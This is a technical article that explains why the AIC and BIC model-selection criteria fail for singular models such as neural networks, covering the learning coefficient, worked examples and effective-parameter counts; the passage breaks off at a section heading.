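# Why AIC and BIC break for neural networks, and what replaces them

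## What AIC and BIC estimate, and the conditions they assume

Model selection means choosing among statistical models whose parameters have been fitted to the same data. The two standard tools are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the early 1970s, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Each scores a fitted model by adding a penalty for the number of parameters to the model's misfit to the data, and the model with the lowest score is selected. Once the models are fitted, computing the scores requires only n, the number of data points, and d, the number of parameters. But the penalties are derived under conditions that neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, violate. Researchers have proposed several replacements for comparing trained networks and for comparing explanations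 of what a network computes. How well these replacements work matters most when a safety decision depends on the comparison.

A penalty is necessary because choosing by fit alone always favors the largest model. Every quadratic is a special case of a cubic, so the best cubic fits any data at least as well as the best quadratic. Schwarz (1978) began from this problem in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) demonstrate it in *Model Selection Techniques* with a time series in which each value depended on the previous three. They fitted models that used from one to fifteen previous values. The error on the fitted data fell with each added value, but the error on fresh data was lowest with three.

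### Loss on new data and free energy

A statistical model gives a probability p(x | w) to each possible observation x once its d parameters have values w. The likelihood of w is the probability that the model, with those values, gives to the observed data. Products of many small probabilities are awkward, so it is easier to work with the log loss, the average over the data of minus the log probability:

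$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid w).$$

The setting with the lowest log loss, ŵ, also has the highest likelihood. Let L(w) be the average log loss on new observations from the same source. We can't compute L(w) directly because it depends on the unknown true distribution.

Statisticians measure the distance from that true distribution, q, to the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x | w)). It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes L(w) as this divergence plus the entropy of q. Since the entropy is the same for every model, minimizing the loss on new data also minimizes the divergence from q.

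A Bayesian analysis adds a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameter settings that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over settings after seeing the data. The rescaling constant is the marginal likelihood,

$$Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

which is the probability the model gives the data, averaged over its prior. Minus its logarithm is the free energy, F = −log Z_n, and lower is better. A flexible model spreads its prior over a great many settings, most of which fit badly and pull the average down, so the free energy charges for size before anyone adds a penalty.

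AIC estimates L(ŵ), the loss of the fitted model on new data, while BIC estimates the free energy F. Ohzeki (2026) points out in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* that AIC corrects a loss per data point, whereas free energy is a total over all n of them. AIC also concerns the next observation after fitting, while the marginal likelihood concerns the whole data set with the parameters still spread over the prior. If the candidate models start out equally probable, the one with the lowest free energy is the most probable given the data, but it need not be the best predictor.

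### Where AIC's penalty comes from

The training loss L_n(ŵ) is too optimistic because it is computed on the same data used to choose ŵ. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) gives the standard calculation of the size of this bias, which compares ŵ with w₀, the setting with the lowest loss on new data.

Close to its minimum the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, with curvature given by the matrix J of second derivatives. Seen from the bottom of the training bowl, at ŵ, the setting w₀ lies higher by

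$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat w - w_0)^{\top} J\,(\hat w - w_0).$$

The true loss is lowest at w₀, and at ŵ it is higher by the same expression. Moving from w₀ to ŵ therefore lowers the training loss and raises the true loss by equal amounts. This step requires a unique w₀, because the distance from ŵ to the best setting is not well defined when several settings tie for best.

The size of the expression follows from a version of the central limit theorem. As n grows with d fixed, ŵ − w₀ approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance J⁻¹/n, if the model can represent the true distribution. In that case J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's predictions change as its parameters move in each direction. Averaging the quadratic expression over that Gaussian multiplies J by its inverse, leaving d/2n.

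Every direction in parameter space thus contributes 1/(2n), whatever its curvature. An estimation error of a given size raises the loss more in a steep direction than in a shallow one, but the estimate is also more precise there, and the two effects cancel exactly. This is why AIC's penalty depends only on the number of parameters. The cancellation requires an invertible Fisher matrix, because in a direction with no curvature the product of curvature and variance is zero times infinity.

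Adding the two halves gives an average gap of d/n between loss on new data and training loss. Multiplied by 2n, which is only a convention, the corrected loss becomes

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2nL_n(\hat w) + 2d.$$

If the model cannot represent the true distribution, the two matrices do not cancel exactly, and the gap depends on both of them instead of on d. Takeuchi's information criterion uses this more general form, but it takes a lot of computation, and Ding and colleagues report that analysts rarely use it.

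### Where BIC's penalty comes from

BIC comes from Laplace's method, a way to approximate an integral whose integrand has one sharp peak. With enough data the integrand of Z_n concentrates around ŵ. Replace the log-likelihood there by its quadratic approximation, hold the prior at its value φ(ŵ), and the integral becomes a Gaussian one with an exact answer:

$$F \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n - \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\log\det J - \log\varphi(\hat w).$$

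Only the first two terms grow with n. Schwarz kept those, and doubling them gives the usual form,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = 2nL_n(\hat w) + d\log n.$$

The (d/2) log n penalty in BIC comes from the volume of the posterior relative to the prior. The posterior has a width of about 1/√n in each direction, so over d directions it fills a fraction of the prior of order n^(−d/2), and minus the log of that fraction gives the penalty. For one parameter with a prior of width 1 and n = 10,000, the posterior is about 0.01 wide, and −log 0.01 = ½ log 10,000 ≈ 4.6.

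This derivation also needs all three conditions. Laplace's method in this form assumes one peak, so there must be a single best setting. The peak's width is of order 1/√n only in directions with curvature. If the Fisher matrix has no inverse, det J is zero and the formula fails. The dropped terms are negligible only when d is fixed and n grows, because they are constant in n but generally grow with d. One of them, (d/2) log 2π, is 0.92 per parameter.

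Even in the best case, BIC is a coarse estimate of free energy. According to *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), leaving out the prior introduces an error that stays roughly constant as the amount of data grows. This error matters little when the free energies of two models differ by hundreds, but it can change which model BIC favors when they differ by one or two.

### A worked example: two nested regressions

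For example, suppose two models are fitted to 1,000 measurements of a quantity y at various values of x. Model A is a straight line with Gaussian noise and has d = 3 parameters (intercept, slope and noise variance). Model B adds a term in x², so d = 4. The models are nested because B reduces to A when the coefficient on x² is zero. The average squared residual is 1.000 under A and 0.996 under B. For Gaussian regression, 2nL_n(ŵ) equals n times the log of that average, plus a constant that is the same for both models and is omitted from the table.

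| | Model A (line) | Model B (adds x²) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| n log(average squared residual) | 0.00 | −4.01 | −4.01 |
| AIC (adds 2d) | 6.00 | 3.99 | −2.01 |
| BIC (adds d log n, with log 1,000 = 6.91) | 20.72 | 23.62 | +2.90 |

AIC selects B and BIC selects A, although the arithmetic is correct and the conditions for both criteria hold. Dividing the AIC difference by 2n gives an estimate that B's log loss will be about 0.001 lower per new observation. Halving the BIC difference and exponentiating gives odds of roughly 4 to 1 for A, up to the constant factor that BIC ignores. Both results could be roughly right if the data have a small but real curvature.

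The extra term improved the fit by 4.01, which exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter but not BIC's penalty of 6.91. BIC has the heavier penalty from 8 observations upward, because log 8 is just over 2. If the true coefficient on x² were zero, the improvement would still exceed 2 with probability about 0.157, and *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) shows that this probability does not fall as data accumulate. The chance of exceeding 6.91 is about 0.009, and with a million observations BIC's threshold rises to 13.8 and the chance drops to about 0.0002. BIC, unlike AIC, is consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting the true model tends to one when that model is among the candidates.

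That argument for BIC depends on the list including a true model. Ding and colleagues ran both criteria on simulated series of 500 points and scored each choice by its efficiency, the smallest achievable excess loss divided by the excess loss of the selected model. On the series with three true lags, BIC averaged 0.99 and AIC 0.78. On a series that no finite number of lags reproduces exactly, AIC averaged 0.77 and BIC 0.56, because BIC picked models that were too small. On a third series, the list included the true model, which had ten lags, but AIC still scored higher, 0.71 to 0.55, because 500 points were too few to support ten coefficients.

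No penalty can entirely remove the conflict between AIC and BIC. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that in regression no procedure can be consistent and also achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. Arlot and Celisse (2009) discuss this result as the AIC-BIC dilemma in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that the same tension exists for mixture models, which combine several simpler distributions into one. Users therefore have to decide whether their aim is prediction or identification before they can usefully interpret either score.

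### How much the conditions demand

The formal assumptions are stricter than the sketches above suggest. Chen and colleagues' assumptions for AIC include identifiability, which means that different parameter values give different distributions, and a log-likelihood with three continuous derivatives, all within fixed bounds. Schwarz's own proof covered a narrower class, linear submodels of exponential families, where the matrix of second derivatives is automatically positive definite and the peak is unique. For the general Laplace argument, *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) lists four assumptions: large n, a regular model, a dimension that stays constant as n grows, and an uninformative prior. A regular model has a one-to-one map from parameters to distributions and an invertible Fisher matrix.

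Ding and colleagues note that proofs for this family of methods often also require d to grow more slowly than the square root of n. By that standard, a regression with four coefficients and 1,000 data points has few enough parameters, but a model with more parameters than data points has far too many.

BIC can still be useful for choosing a model when one of its conditions fails. In *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, Nguyen and Hirose (2026) study factor analysis, which explains correlations among many measured variables by a few hidden factors. Its parameters are not identifiable, since rotating the hidden factors leaves the predictions unchanged. Nguyen and Hirose nevertheless prove, under conditions on the distributions themselves, that BIC finds the right number of factors as n grows. Their theorem does not make BIC a valid estimate of free energy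 in this setting. This distinction matters for neural networks because a score can rank a short list of candidates correctly even when its numerical value is meaningless.

### Testing on held-out data

A simpler way to estimate loss on new data is hold-out testing, in which the analyst fits each model on one part of the data and measures its loss on the rest. The held-out points had no influence on ŵ, so this estimate doesn't have the optimistic bias of the training loss and needs no penalty. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results. V-fold cross-validation divides the data into V equal parts and uses each part once as the test set, which requires fitting each model V times. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case V = n, where each test set is a single point.

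Arlot and Celisse attribute the appeal of cross-validation to its generality. The argument for it assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution, but it places no conditions on the Fisher matrix and doesn't require a parameter count. In regular models, leave-one-out cross-validation becomes equivalent to AIC as n grows. Splits that hold back nearly all the data for testing behave more like BIC.

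Comparing models on held-out data is less precise. In the regression example, the two models' predictions typically differ by about 0.06, so the difference in their log losses has a standard deviation of about 0.06 per observation. With 200 held-out points, the standard error is about 0.0045, more than four times the 0.001 advantage that AIC estimated for B. Reducing the standard error to the size of that advantage would take about 4,000 held-out points. Held-out loss also describes performance only on data like the test set. It does not estimate free energy, and it cannot distinguish two models that make the same predictions on such data.

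Held-out testing is routine in machine learning and applies to neural networks unchanged. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights and offsets are its d parameters, which can number in the billions. Stochastic gradient descent trains the network from random starting values, lowering the average loss in many small steps, each based on a random sample of the data. We can put the resulting loss and parameter count into the AIC and BIC formulas, but Watanabe lists neural networks among the singular models, for which neither derivation is valid.

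## Why non-identifiable parameters break AIC and BIC

A model is singular when different parameter settings give the same distribution, or when its Fisher information matrix is not invertible at some setting. Neural networks meet both conditions. The harm to AIC and BIC depends on whether the equivalent settings are isolated points or form continuous curves and surfaces.

### Where networks lose identifiability

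In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has its own incoming weights and offset, and the output is a weighted sum of the units' values. Swapping two units along with their weights and offsets changes the parameter vector but not the predictions. If the nonlinear function is tanh, reversing the signs of a unit's offset and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the predictions unchanged, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). With ten hidden units, these two symmetries make a typical parameter vector one of 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, that give the same predictions.

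Many networks use ReLU instead, the function that returns u when u is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and offset into a ReLU unit doubles its value, and halving its output weight cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so each setting lies on a continuous curve of equivalent settings. Predictions do not change along the curve, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction and has no inverse. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network has no inverse at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

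Tanh networks lose identifiability in this continuous way only at special settings. If a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If its incoming weights are all zero, the unit's value is zero, so its output weight can take any value. And if two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their output weights affects the predictions. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) calls these settings the critical set and points out that Gaussian mixtures have a similar one. When two components share a mean, the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them.

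Model selection constantly runs into non-identifiable settings. Suppose the true function needs one tanh unit and the analyst fits two. Every setting that reproduces the true function then has either a unit that contributes nothing or two units that duplicate each other. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, states the general rule that, apart from the finite symmetries, the best setting is non-identifiable exactly when a smaller network could represent the true function. A criterion meant to detect surplus units therefore has to work at these settings.

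### Isolated copies and flat directions

Swaps and sign reversals have little effect on AIC and BIC because the copies they produce are isolated. With enough data, the integrand of the marginal likelihood has one sharp peak per copy, all of the same shape, and Laplace's method works on each peak separately. The integral is then the number of copies times the contribution of one. For ten tanh units, this lowers the free energy by log(3.7 billion), or about 22, but BIC already ignores terms that do not grow with n. AIC isn't affected either, because its derivation can use the distance from ŵ to the nearest copy of w₀.

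BIC's penalty of ½ log n per parameter comes from a posterior that narrows like 1/√n in every direction. If a continuous set of parameter settings gives the same likelihood, the posterior never narrows along that set, however much data arrives, but BIC still adds ½ log n for that direction.

If the number of flat directions were the same everywhere, BIC would be easy to repair. For ReLU rescaling alone, the analyst could fix the length of each unit's incoming weight vector at one, which removes one parameter per unit, and apply BIC to the remaining parameters. Wei and colleagues call a model minimally singular if its excess loss near each best setting is a sum of squares in fewer than d coordinates. The number of those coordinates then replaces d in BIC.

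Counting fewer parameters does not fix BIC when a network has surplus units. For example, a two-unit tanh network without offsets has a surplus unit if the true function needs only one. The best settings then include two lines. On one, the first unit matches the true function, and the second has an output weight of zero and any incoming weight. On the other, both units have the correct incoming weight, and their output weights add up to the correct value. The lines cross where the second unit has the correct incoming weight and an output weight of zero. At that point, no smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares, which a reduced parameter count would require.

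### The smallest case

The same crossing appears in a network with a single hidden unit and two parameters,

$$y = a\tanh(bx) + \text{noise},$$

when the true output is zero. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The model matches the truth whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross. On each arm the Fisher matrix has one nonzero direction, and at the center it is zero in every direction.

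Write K(w) for the excess loss, L(w) − L(w₀). Here K is half the average of a²tanh²(bx). For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, and if the inputs have mean zero and variance 2 this gives K ≈ a²b². Let the prior be uniform, with a and b each between −1 and 1. Apart from the effect of the noise, which changes the free energy by an amount that stays bounded, the factor that determines the penalty is

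$$Z = \frac{1}{4}\int_{-1}^{1}\!\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-n a^2b^2}\,da\,db.$$

The integrand depends only on the product t = |ab|. Under the uniform prior t has density −log t, which rises without limit near zero because either factor can make the product small. Substituting s = √n·t gives

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{-nt^2}(-\log t)\,dt = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{\sqrt n} e^{-s^2}\left(\tfrac12\log n - \log s\right)ds \approx \frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,\frac{\log n + 1.96}{\sqrt n}.$$

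Z therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2) log n, and the free energy grows as ½ log n − log log n. The factor n^(−1/2) comes from the product ab, the only quantity the data constrain. The factor log n comes from the arms of the cross, where one parameter is close to zero and the other is free. BIC, with d = 2, instead adds (d/2) log n = log n.

| n | −log Z from the integral | ½ log n − log log n | BIC's (d/2) log n |
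|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 3.01 | 2.38 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 4.28 | 13.82 |

At a million observations, BIC's penalty is too large by 8.9, so it understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 7,000. The two-term formula is off by 0.7, the kind of constant that BIC also omits in regular models. Replacing a²b² with the ordinary bowl a² + b² gives 14.06, which is within 0.25 of BIC's figure.

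An error of this size can change which model is chosen. Suppose the hidden unit raises the log-likelihood of the million observations by 8, compared with a model whose output is always zero. In the same approximation, this corresponds to a fitted product ab of about 0.003. Integrating over the prior gives odds of about 15 to 1 in favor of the unit. BIC subtracts a penalty of 13.8 from the gain of 8, which gives odds of more than 300 to 1 against the unit.

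### The learning coefficient

We can describe any model in this way by asking how much of the prior lies close to the best loss. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the settings with K(w) < t. As t shrinks, under conditions discussed below,

$$V(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1t\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means the low-loss region shrinks slowly.

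The link to free energy is that e^(−nK) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), and minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n. Watanabe proved the general formula,

$$F \approx nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n.$$

The error in this approximation is random, and its distribution settles down as n grows.

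In a regular model, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each of d directions is proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2, m = 1, and the formula reduces to BIC. In the a²b² example, V(t) = √t(1 + ½ log(1/t)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At t = 10⁻⁶, the low-loss region contains 0.8% of the prior probability, about ten thousand times as much as the corresponding region for the bowl a² + b².

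For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates that makes K locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), and multiplies the prior volume by a factor u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). Each coordinate with k_j > 0 then has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it in any one region. The loss a²b² already has this form, and both its ratios are ½.

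Watanabe works through a network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. If the inputs are symmetric and the true output is zero, a network with output a(bx + b²x²) + cx has this loss, up to constants. K is zero on two lines, a = c = 0 and b = c = 0. Near a point on the second line where a is not zero, we can replace c with u = ab + c, which gives K = u² + a²b⁴. The region where K < t then has a width of order √t in u and t^(1/4) in b, while a is free, so its volume shrinks like t^(3/4) as t goes to zero. Near the first line, away from the crossing, K is quadratic in two directions, so the volume shrinks like t. This is faster than t^(3/4), so it doesn't affect the overall rate.

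Watanabe's full calculation, which includes the point where the lines cross, gives λ = 3/4 and m = 1. BIC uses d/2 = 3/2 in place of λ, so at a million observations its penalty is 20.7 instead of 10.4. λ depends on how fast the loss rises in each direction, not only on how many directions affect the loss. A direction in which the loss rises as the square contributes ½, but here b raises the loss only as the fourth power, so it contributes ¼.

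Wei and colleagues cite Watanabe's result that λ is at most d/2 when some setting of the model represents the truth exactly and the prior is positive at the true settings. BIC's penalty is then an upper bound on the correct one to leading order. The bound can be very loose, and no universal factor can correct it, because λ depends on the true distribution as well as on the model and the prior. If the true a and b in the tanh example are both nonzero, the best settings are two isolated points and λ returns to 1. But this value is a good guide only when there are enough data to distinguish the curve tanh(bx) from the straight line bx, which takes a very large n if the effect is weak.

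The formula is hard to use directly because λ depends on the unknown truth. Researchers have worked out λ for particular families, including some small networks and mixture models. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any two-parameter model whose excess loss is equivalent to a polynomial. They applied it to networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and found that λ can fall as layers are added. A one-parameter example helps show why. If a network multiplies its input by the same weight w in each of D layers, and the true output is zero, then K is proportional to w^(2D) and λ = 1/(2D), so λ falls with depth while the parameter count stays at one. For networks of realistic size, λ has to be estimated, but Watanabe's WBIC estimates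 the free energy without requiring the value of λ.

Watanabe's proof of the formula assumes that the parameter set is bounded and that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point. Tanh networks satisfy the analyticity assumption, but ReLU networks don't satisfy it as stated because ReLU has a corner. If no parameter setting represents the true distribution exactly, the proof also needs a condition on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies, which a singular model can violate. This condition is a serious one because networks trained on real data probably never represent the true distribution exactly.

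### Why AIC's correction fails

AIC concerns the loss of one fitted setting, so replacing d/2 by λ does not repair it. Its derivation requires ŵ to scatter around w₀ like a Gaussian with covariance J⁻¹/n. To see what happens instead, return to y = a·tanh(bx) with a true output of zero, and hold b fixed. The model is now a regression on one known feature, and fitting a raises the log-likelihood by ½Y(b)², where

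$$Y(b) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\tanh(bx_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tanh^2(bx_i)}}$$

is a standard normal variable. Twice the gain therefore follows the chi-squared law with one degree of freedom, exactly as regular theory predicts for one parameter.

Fitting b means choosing the value with the largest Y(b)². Twice the gain is then distributed as the maximum of a family of correlated squared normals, rather than as the chi-squared with two degrees of freedom that regular theory predicts. The noise determines the estimate of b, which does not converge with more data even though the fitted function approaches zero. AIC's derivation starts from the distance between ŵ and w₀, which does not shrink here as it does in regular models.

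Amari and colleagues calculate the consequences for two simple models, a network with one hidden unit and a Gaussian whose mean lies on a cone. In both, fitting lowers the training loss and raises the loss on new data by equal amounts, as in the regular case. But the amount is E[max Y²]/(2n) instead of d/(2n), so the correct penalty here would be 2E[max Y²] instead of AIC's 2d.

The replacement can be much smaller than d. For normally distributed inputs, the functions tanh(bx) are all similar, so the correlation between any two of the variables Y(b) is about 0.8 or more, and E[max Y²] is roughly 1.5, compared with AIC's 2. In the cone model the difference can be far larger. With 101 parameters and the true mean at the tip, Amari and colleagues' formula gives about 3.6 for a narrow cone whose sides rise by a tenth of its length, because such a cone behaves almost like a line however many parameters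 describe its surface. The formula gives about 59 when the sides rise at 45 degrees, and nearly the full 101 for a very wide cone.

For networks with offsets, the error is in the opposite direction, because their units can approximate many unrelated functions. A tanh unit with very large incoming weights approximates a step, and its offset can put the step anywhere. Two steps of opposite sign make a bump, which the fit can place over any interval where the noise happens to be mostly positive or mostly negative. Bumps over m separate intervals give m nearly independent normal variables, and the largest of their squares is about 2 log m.

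Fukumizu turned this idea into a proof by letting m grow as a power of n. With at least two surplus units and no bound on the weights, the gain in log-likelihood is at least of order log n. With one surplus unit, the gain still eventually exceeds any fixed number, because the network can put steps closer and closer to the edge of the data. AIC's penalty for a surplus unit does not grow with n, so with enough data the gain will exceed the penalty and AIC will keep the unit.

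Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, found a compatible result for least-squares fitting. When a network is larger than the true function requires, its training error is lower and its error on new data is higher than in regular models. Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui with first noticing the problem, in 1993, after AIC had worked poorly for choosing network size. They also suggest that the differences between regular and singular models explain why published simulations disagreed about whether AIC or a BIC-like criterion was better.

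*Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) derives the limiting distribution of the likelihood gain when the parameters stay in a suitable bounded set. Under this condition the gain stays finite, and its limit is again the largest value of a squared Gaussian process. AIC's penalty is still wrong, but whether it is too large or too small depends on the true function, the activation function, and how large the weights can become.

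A Bayesian forecaster avoids part of this problem by averaging predictions over the posterior. Wei and colleagues report that, to leading order, the average excess loss is λ/n for this forecast and C/n for the single parameter setting with the highest likelihood. The constant C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process and is typically larger than d/2. In regular models, λ and C are equal. A small learning coefficient λ therefore keeps the Bayesian forecast's average excess loss small, but it does not guarantee that one trained network predicts well.

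### Too many parameters and unfinished training

AIC and BIC have two other problems in deep learning, neither of which requires non-identifiable parameters. One arises when the number of parameters, d, exceeds the number of observations, n. A linear regression on 2,000 independent random features is a regular model, with a unique best setting and an invertible Fisher matrix. But 1,000 observations put at most 1,000 constraints on its 2,000 coefficients, so at least 1,000 directions are flat for this data set. More data would remove these flat directions, but not those of a ReLU network.

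Such a regression can fit all 1,000 points exactly, and which model AIC and BIC select then depends on how the analyst treats the noise. If the noise variance is known to be 1, a correct small model has a sum of squared residuals of about 1,000, so a perfect fit lowers 2nL_n by only about 1,000. AIC adds 4,000 for the coefficients and BIC adds about 13,800, so both select the small model, whether or not the large one predicts well. If the noise variance is also fitted, a perfect fit makes its estimate go to zero and the log loss go to minus infinity, so both criteria select the large model, whatever the penalty.

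Replacing d/2 with λ is not enough in this case, because Watanabe's formula is also derived by letting n grow while the model stays fixed. The Interpolating Information Criterion is instead derived for models that fit their data exactly.

Training may also fail to reach the maximum of the likelihood. Both criteria use L_n(ŵ), the lowest possible training loss, but practitioners stop training after a set time or when held-out error begins to rise. Even a small shortfall matters because the formulas multiply it by n. With a million observations, a training loss 0.00001 above its minimum adds 10 to nL_n. That is more than the error in BIC's penalty in the two-parameter example, and enough to make a good architecture look worse than a poorer one that trained faster.

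Singular settings also slow training. Amari and colleagues describe how this happens when two units of a network become nearly identical. If the function they share is the best that a single unit can do, the gradient is zero along the whole line of settings that divide the output weight between them. Part of that line can attract the parameters, which then drift along it until they reach a part from which they can escape, producing a long plateau in the loss curve. If training stops on the plateau, the two-unit network performs like a one-unit network, but AIC and BIC still penalize it for two units.

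Training for too long can also make a network worse on new data. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, found strong overtraining of this kind in experiments on networks with surplus hidden units. The number of parameters d stays the same throughout training, so a penalty based on d is the same whether training stops early or late.

### When BIC still selects the right model

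BIC can select the correct model even where it misstates the free energy, because consistency only requires the penalty to grow at a suitable rate. The penalty for surplus parameters must grow faster than the log-likelihood gain from fitting noise, but more slowly than n, because omitting real structure lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to n. A penalty of (d/2) log n can meet both conditions even when it is several times too large as an estimate of free energy.

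*Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (Rynkiewicz, 2008) proves that, under certain assumptions, BIC finds the true number of hidden units in a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, with probability tending to one as the sample size n grows. The theorem assumes that the true function is itself a network of this type, that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and that each unit's incoming weights stay a minimum distance from zero. Under these assumptions, the likelihood gain from surplus units remains bounded as n grows. The proof rewrites the parameters as two groups, one identifiable and one not.

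For unbounded weights, Rynkiewicz takes Fukumizu's log n result to mean that BIC is no longer consistent. AIC clearly fails in this setting, but Fukumizu's lower bound alone does not show that BIC does. The gain from surplus units and BIC's penalty both grow like log n, so the constants matter. Two surplus tanh units with one input add six parameters, which raises BIC's penalty by 3 log n, while Fukumizu's proof guarantees a gain of only a small fraction of log n.

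The most recent positive result is Nguyen and Hirose's 2026 theorem on factor analysis. Factor models have a source of ambiguity besides rotation. A surplus factor can account for part of the variance of a single measured variable while that variable's noise term shrinks to compensate, so a curve of parameter values gives the same covariance matrix.

Nguyen and Hirose avoid these ambiguities by working with the covariance matrix. The Gaussian likelihood depends on the factors only through that matrix, and when a candidate model contains the true matrix, the expected log-likelihood falls off quadratically around it. They show that surplus factors then raise the log-likelihood by at most a multiple of log log n. If the difference between the models' penalties grows faster than log log n but more slowly than n, the criterion selects the smallest correct number of factors at every sufficiently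 large sample size. With ten measured variables, for example, going from two factors to three adds eight parameters, which increases BIC's penalty by 4 log n. The difference between AIC's penalties stays constant as n grows, so the theorem does not cover AIC.

The theorem also holds when no candidate is correct, provided that all the best-fitting models share the same best covariance matrices. Otherwise, the log-likelihoods of two equally good models can differ by chance by an amount of order √n, which for large n exceeds a penalty of order log n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of measured variables and a fixed list of candidates, so it does not cover models that grow with the data. Nguyen and Hirose see no conflict with singular learning theory, which has a different aim.

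Another way to defend BIC is to use Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix and is therefore zero wherever that matrix has no inverse. This lowers the prior probability near the settings that make λ small. In the tanh example, the prior density near the center of the cross is proportional to |a||b|³. The region where a²b² < t then has a prior volume proportional to t, so λ rises from ½ to 1, with m = 1, and the penalty is exactly BIC's log n.

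More generally, λ is never below d/2 under Jeffreys' prior. In the coordinates that define λ, the determinant gives the prior volume a power h_j of at least k_j·d − 1, so every ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) is at least d/2. Amari and colleagues found the matching effect on prediction in their two simple models. The Bayesian forecast's average excess loss was 1/(2n) under a uniform prior, whatever the number of parameters, and the number of parameters divided by 2n under Jeffreys' prior.

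This shows that BIC's penalty can be right for a singular model if the prior gives almost no weight to the simpler functions the model contains. Most priors on network weights, such as uniform or Gaussian priors, instead give those functions a large share of the probability, because the priors are positive at settings with idle or duplicate units and many of those settings produce the same function. With a uniform or Gaussian prior, and a true function that a smaller network can represent, λ is at most d/2 and usually well below it.

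## Effective-parameter counts and where they fail

One way to repair AIC and BIC is to replace the parameter count d with the number of directions in parameter space that the data constrain. Statisticians used such effective-parameter counts for smoothing methods by the end of the 1970s, and neural network researchers adapted them in the early 1990s. The counts all equal d for ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than data points and a correct noise model. For neural networks, they rely on a quadratic approximation to the loss, and this approximation fails in singular models.

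### Degrees of freedom

Many regression methods predict with weighted sums of the training outputs. If y is the vector of n outputs and ŷ the vector of fitted values, then ŷ = Sy, where the smoothing matrix S depends only on the inputs. The method's degrees of freedom are the trace of this matrix,

$$\mathrm{tr}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

Each term in the trace is how much a fitted value changes when its own output changes by one unit, so the trace is large when the fit follows individual data points closely. In least squares with d < n, S projects the outputs onto a d-dimensional space, and its trace is d. A method that averages the outputs of the k nearest training points has n/k degrees of freedom, although it has no coefficients. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) describe two other definitions in *A U-turn on Double Descent*: tr(SSᵀ), based on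 the variance of the fitted values, and tr(2S − SSᵀ), based on the size of the residuals. All three agree for least squares but differ once a penalty shrinks the coefficients.

Ridge regression has such a penalty, α/2 times the squared length of the coefficient vector. If the noise has variance 1, this amounts to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α on each coefficient, and α is the precision of the prior. The trace becomes

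$$\mathrm{tr}(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\alpha},$$

where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of XᵀX and X is the n × d matrix of inputs. A direction with μ far above α adds almost 1 to the count, and a direction with μ far below α adds almost nothing.

### MacKay's and Moody's counts

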